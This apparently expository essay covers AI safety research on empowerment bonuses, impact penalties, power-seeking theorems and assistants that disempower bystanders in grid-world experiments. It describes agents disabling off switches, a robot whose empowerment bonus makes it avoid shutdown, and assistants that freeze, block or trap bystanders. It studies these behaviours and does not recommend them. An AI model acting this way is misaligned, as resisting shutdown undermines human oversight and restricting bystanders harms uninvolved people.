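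In an experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With inaction as the baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. In that baseline the episode ends early, so staying on counts as a gain, which only the second penalty discourages. However, the second penalty also discourages useful changes.

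The choice of baseline matters too. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took sushi off the belt to stop a customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. They expected an agent that maximises its own empowerment to interfere in the same way.

### Rewarding influence

If reducing an agent's empowerment is a plausible though flawed way to make it safer, rewarding empowerment should cause some concern. An agent has no empowerment once it is switched off, so an empowerment bonus gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

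Suppose a robot can work in any of three places or be off. From each workplace it can reach all four states in one step, including the one it is in, so its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. Once off, it stays off, so its empowerment is 0 bits. It has finished the important work, so its reward per step is 1.0 for being off and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in the three workplaces. Without an empowerment bonus, the best long-run policy is to switch off, but with any bonus λ above 0.05 per bit, the robot stays on.

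Agents may also keep their options open without a bonus, because options help them earn their reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this precise. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible rewards R, of what an agent could earn from there if it acted optimally:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big]$$

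The subtraction removes the reward for already being in s, and the fraction turns the rest into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. A workplace has a power of 4/5, the expected value of the largest of four draws.

To work out what most reward functions favour, Turner and colleagues permute a reward function, reassigning its values among the states. In the example, being off is best in only six of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards. They prove a general version for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time. If such an agent can also stay indefinitely in a state other than off, at least as many permutations favour ending up elsewhere as favour being off.

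With a bonus of λ = 0.1, the robot would stay on under all 24 assignments. Without the bonus, whether it allows shutdown depends on the reward, so a designer can choose a reward that makes shutdown best. The bonus counts against shutdown whatever the reward is.

The theorems apply to optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Results for other discounts require the larger set of options to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, a symmetry that many environments lack. The proof also gives every permutation equal weight, although designers try to pick good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and they only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends the results to agents that aren't optimal.

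More power isn't always better for the agent, either. In one of their examples, an agent can go to a state from which it can reach three final states or to another from which it can reach only two. The first state has more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but the second is the better choice for two thirds of the rewards, because gaining power is a detour for those. An agent with a large enough empowerment bonus would take the detour anyway.

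Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems don't show that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and an agent could want power in Turner and colleagues' sense in order to save the whales. He also doubts that we can learn much about a trained agent by permuting rewards, since a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her isn't just lucky not to have the opposite values.

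His most interesting objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. With ten such states and three workplaces, the best of the 13 states is in Dreamland under 77% of the permutations. If this count predicted how agents behave, we could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they would instead see that its states are much alike, then we can't predict how they would treat an off switch by counting states.

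An agent with an empowerment bonus can't dismiss Dreamland in this way, because the formula counts every state the agent can distinguish. If the entrance is the only part of Dreamland that workplaces connect to, one-step empowerment is 2 bits in a workplace and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits inside Dreamland. The bonus therefore favours Dreamland even though nobody cares about the options there, as with the useless switches in the hall.

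The doubt about permuted rewards doesn't ease the concern here either. Turner and colleagues have to infer what a particular agent will do from what most rewards favour, whereas an empowerment bonus gives that agent a reason to gain influence. Thorstad's point about degree still applies, since a robot arm with a small bonus for moving the object in front of it has no reason to seek influence over people. The concern grows with the bonus's weight, its horizon and the range of effects it counts. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that results about power-seeking are more likely to predict behaviour when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

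Training could also turn useful power-seeking into something an agent pursues for its own sake. Turner argues that there is a "decent chance" of this because many tasks involve gaining power, and training on them repeatedly reinforces actions that gain it. An empowerment bonus would reinforce such actions even in tasks that don't require them.

An assistant rewarded for a person's empowerment has no direct reason to increase its own, but it may still have an indirect one. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot whose help increases a person's power. For most settings of their model, the robot disables a button that would destroy it, because the person would permanently lose its help. It leaves a pause button working unless the person would use it too often or depends too much on the robot. They also warn that a robot doing research for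 people might make discoveries only it can understand, and so gain more power than it gives them.

### When helping one person restricts another

An assistant that gains no power for itself can still shift influence from one person to another. A manager's scheduling assistant, for example, might book the few available meeting rooms so often that the rest of the team can't find one. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studied such conflicts in grid worlds with a user, an assistant and a bystander. Assistants that inferred the user's goal also disempowered the bystander, which fits the broader title of the current version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

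Yang and colleagues compare the assistant's learned policy π_A with a reference policy π_ref. For each policy, they add up the bystander's effective empowerment along the way:

$$J_B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,I_\pi\big(a^B_{t:t+K-1};\,s_{t+K}\mid s_t\big)\Big],\qquad D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

Here a^B is the bystander's actions. The assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is positive. Suppose the assistant clears the user's path by pushing a box into one of two corridors that the bystander used equally often. The bystander's choice of corridor carried 1 bit. If the bystander would otherwise have had that choice at every step, the discounted loss with γ = 0.9 is 10 bits.

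Pushing the box is what Yang and colleagues call a local tradeoff action. Compared with the reference, it raises the user's present and future empowerment by at least some amount δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. Let η measure how much more often the learned assistant takes such actions than the reference does, with later steps counting for less. Let ε be an upper limit on what the bystander gains from all other differences between the two policies. The theorem is that the assistant disempowers the bystander if

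$$\eta\,\delta_B>\varepsilon$$

With η = 3, δ_B = 0.5 bits and ε = 1 bit, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits. This bound is nearly true by definition, since ε has to cover everything that η and δ_B leave out. Each δ_B already includes effects on later steps, so adding up the losses can count the same harm several times, and ε must correct for that too. The theorem describes how the harm comes about, but it can't identify risky environments in advance, because all three numbers depend on what the assistant has learned.

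### The Disempower-Grid tests

To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of 5 × 5 cells with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which then reappears somewhere else. The assistant learns either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither objective mentions the bystander. There were 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities, and the table gives the share in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

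| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made no significant difference in the first two rows but a large one in the last two. Because the layouts were the same for both objectives, the difference must come from what the assistants learned to do. Giving the assistant more abilities didn't always increase the harm. Among the assistants that maximised empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box instead of only those beside them. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user and is less likely to need one that restricts the bystander.

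The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps had opposite effects on the two assistants. The goal-inferring assistant often froze a bystander who tried to move while the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop those movements. Its low rate may therefore not carry over to other ways of estimating empowerment.

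In the layouts with the most severe harm, one assistant that couldn't pull boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and moving the box would not have helped the user.

That last case counts as disempowerment because the reference policy is an assistant that acts at random, which sometimes moves the box and frees the bystander. If the reference were an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box in place would not count as disempowerment. The reference also changes from row to row, since a random assistant that can freeze people sometimes will. Some of the differences between rows may therefore come from the reference.

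The program measures something narrower than the definition. It tries each of the bystander's possible first actions equally often, has everyone move at random until three steps have passed, and records where the bystander ends up. This shows how much freedom the current layout leaves, but not how the trained assistant would respond. If an assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to leave a room, the bystander would have little influence all along by the definition, but the estimate would drop only after the assistant had frozen them.

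Under the definition itself, the simulated bystander would have almost no effective empowerment to lose, because they follow a planned path to a goal that is part of the state and their next action is therefore nearly certain. Trying all first actions equally often avoids this problem.

The rates also depend on how the program builds layouts. It starts the user where boxes can trap them, which makes help especially valuable, and keeps the remaining boxes away from the bystander's path, so the bystander begins with a clear route. The results show that harm to bystanders can arise easily without a hostile objective, but we can't infer from them how often it would happen in homes or hospitals.

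### What other impact penalties miss

Krakovna and colleagues' penalty depends on which states remain reachable, and the attainable-utility penalty on what the assistant could achieve. Yang and colleagues instead ask whether the bystander's actions affect what happens. Suppose somebody in a powered wheelchair can steer it to any of four rooms, and an assistant takes over the steering. If the assistant drives them through all four rooms, every room remains reachable, but the joystick no longer does anything, so the person's empowerment over where they go falls from 2 bits to 0.

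We could repair a reachability penalty for this case by calculating it from the bystander's actions alone. The repaired penalty would even capture losses that empowerment misses. If the assistant locked the four rooms and opened four others, the person's empowerment would still be 2 bits, just as empowerment could stay the same when the robot swapped sushi for a vase. The repaired penalty would increase because the person could no longer reach the first four rooms, which would matter if they had left their coat in one of them.

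### Sharing influence between people

A natural response is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that considered only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When the objective was the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the others. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less.

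Using the plain sum already involves a judgement about fairness. In a deterministic world, adding two people's empowerment in bits is equivalent to multiplying their numbers of possible outcomes. Sixteen outcomes for the user and one for the bystander therefore count the same as four for each, since both add up to 4 bits. An assistant maximising the sum could take away a bystander's last choice if the user gained enough in return.

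Heitzig and Potham chose a formula that makes such trades harder. It combines the individual power I_h of each person h, which measures their ability to reach goals:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

With ξ = 1, the total is 1 if two people have 2 bits each, and −0.09 if one has 4 bits and the other has none. A larger ξ protects the person with the least power more strongly. If one person drops from 1 bit to 0, the total falls however much others gain, as long as those who gain start with 1 bit each and number at most 2^ξ − 1. That limit is one person for ξ = 1 and 1,023 people for ξ = 10. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme and defend it as a kind of minimal individual right.

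The formula follows from axioms that people could reject. One of them, anonymity, requires the total to stay the same if two people swap their amounts of power. A personal assistant that favours its user violates this axiom, so its designer needs another justification, perhaps that the user pays for the assistant. But payment doesn't obviously entitle the user to block a bystander's way, especially since the bystander never agreed to the arrangement.

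Any weighting also assumes that a bit of empowerment for one person is comparable to a bit for another. The comparison depends on how finely the designer divides each person's actions and outcomes, and on using the same horizon for both. With the wrong choice of outcomes, an assistant could lock a bystander's doors and offset the loss by giving them control of more light switches. Someone must also decide who counts as a bystander, and the assistant would need to know what each one can do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are many.

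Instead of choosing weights, a designer could forbid the assistant to let anyone's empowerment fall below some minimum. Heitzig and Potham consider a similar limit on everyone's total empowerment and warn that it might be impossible to satisfy. If the user and the bystander both need the only corridor, the assistant may be unable to keep both above the minimum, and somebody still has to decide who goes first.
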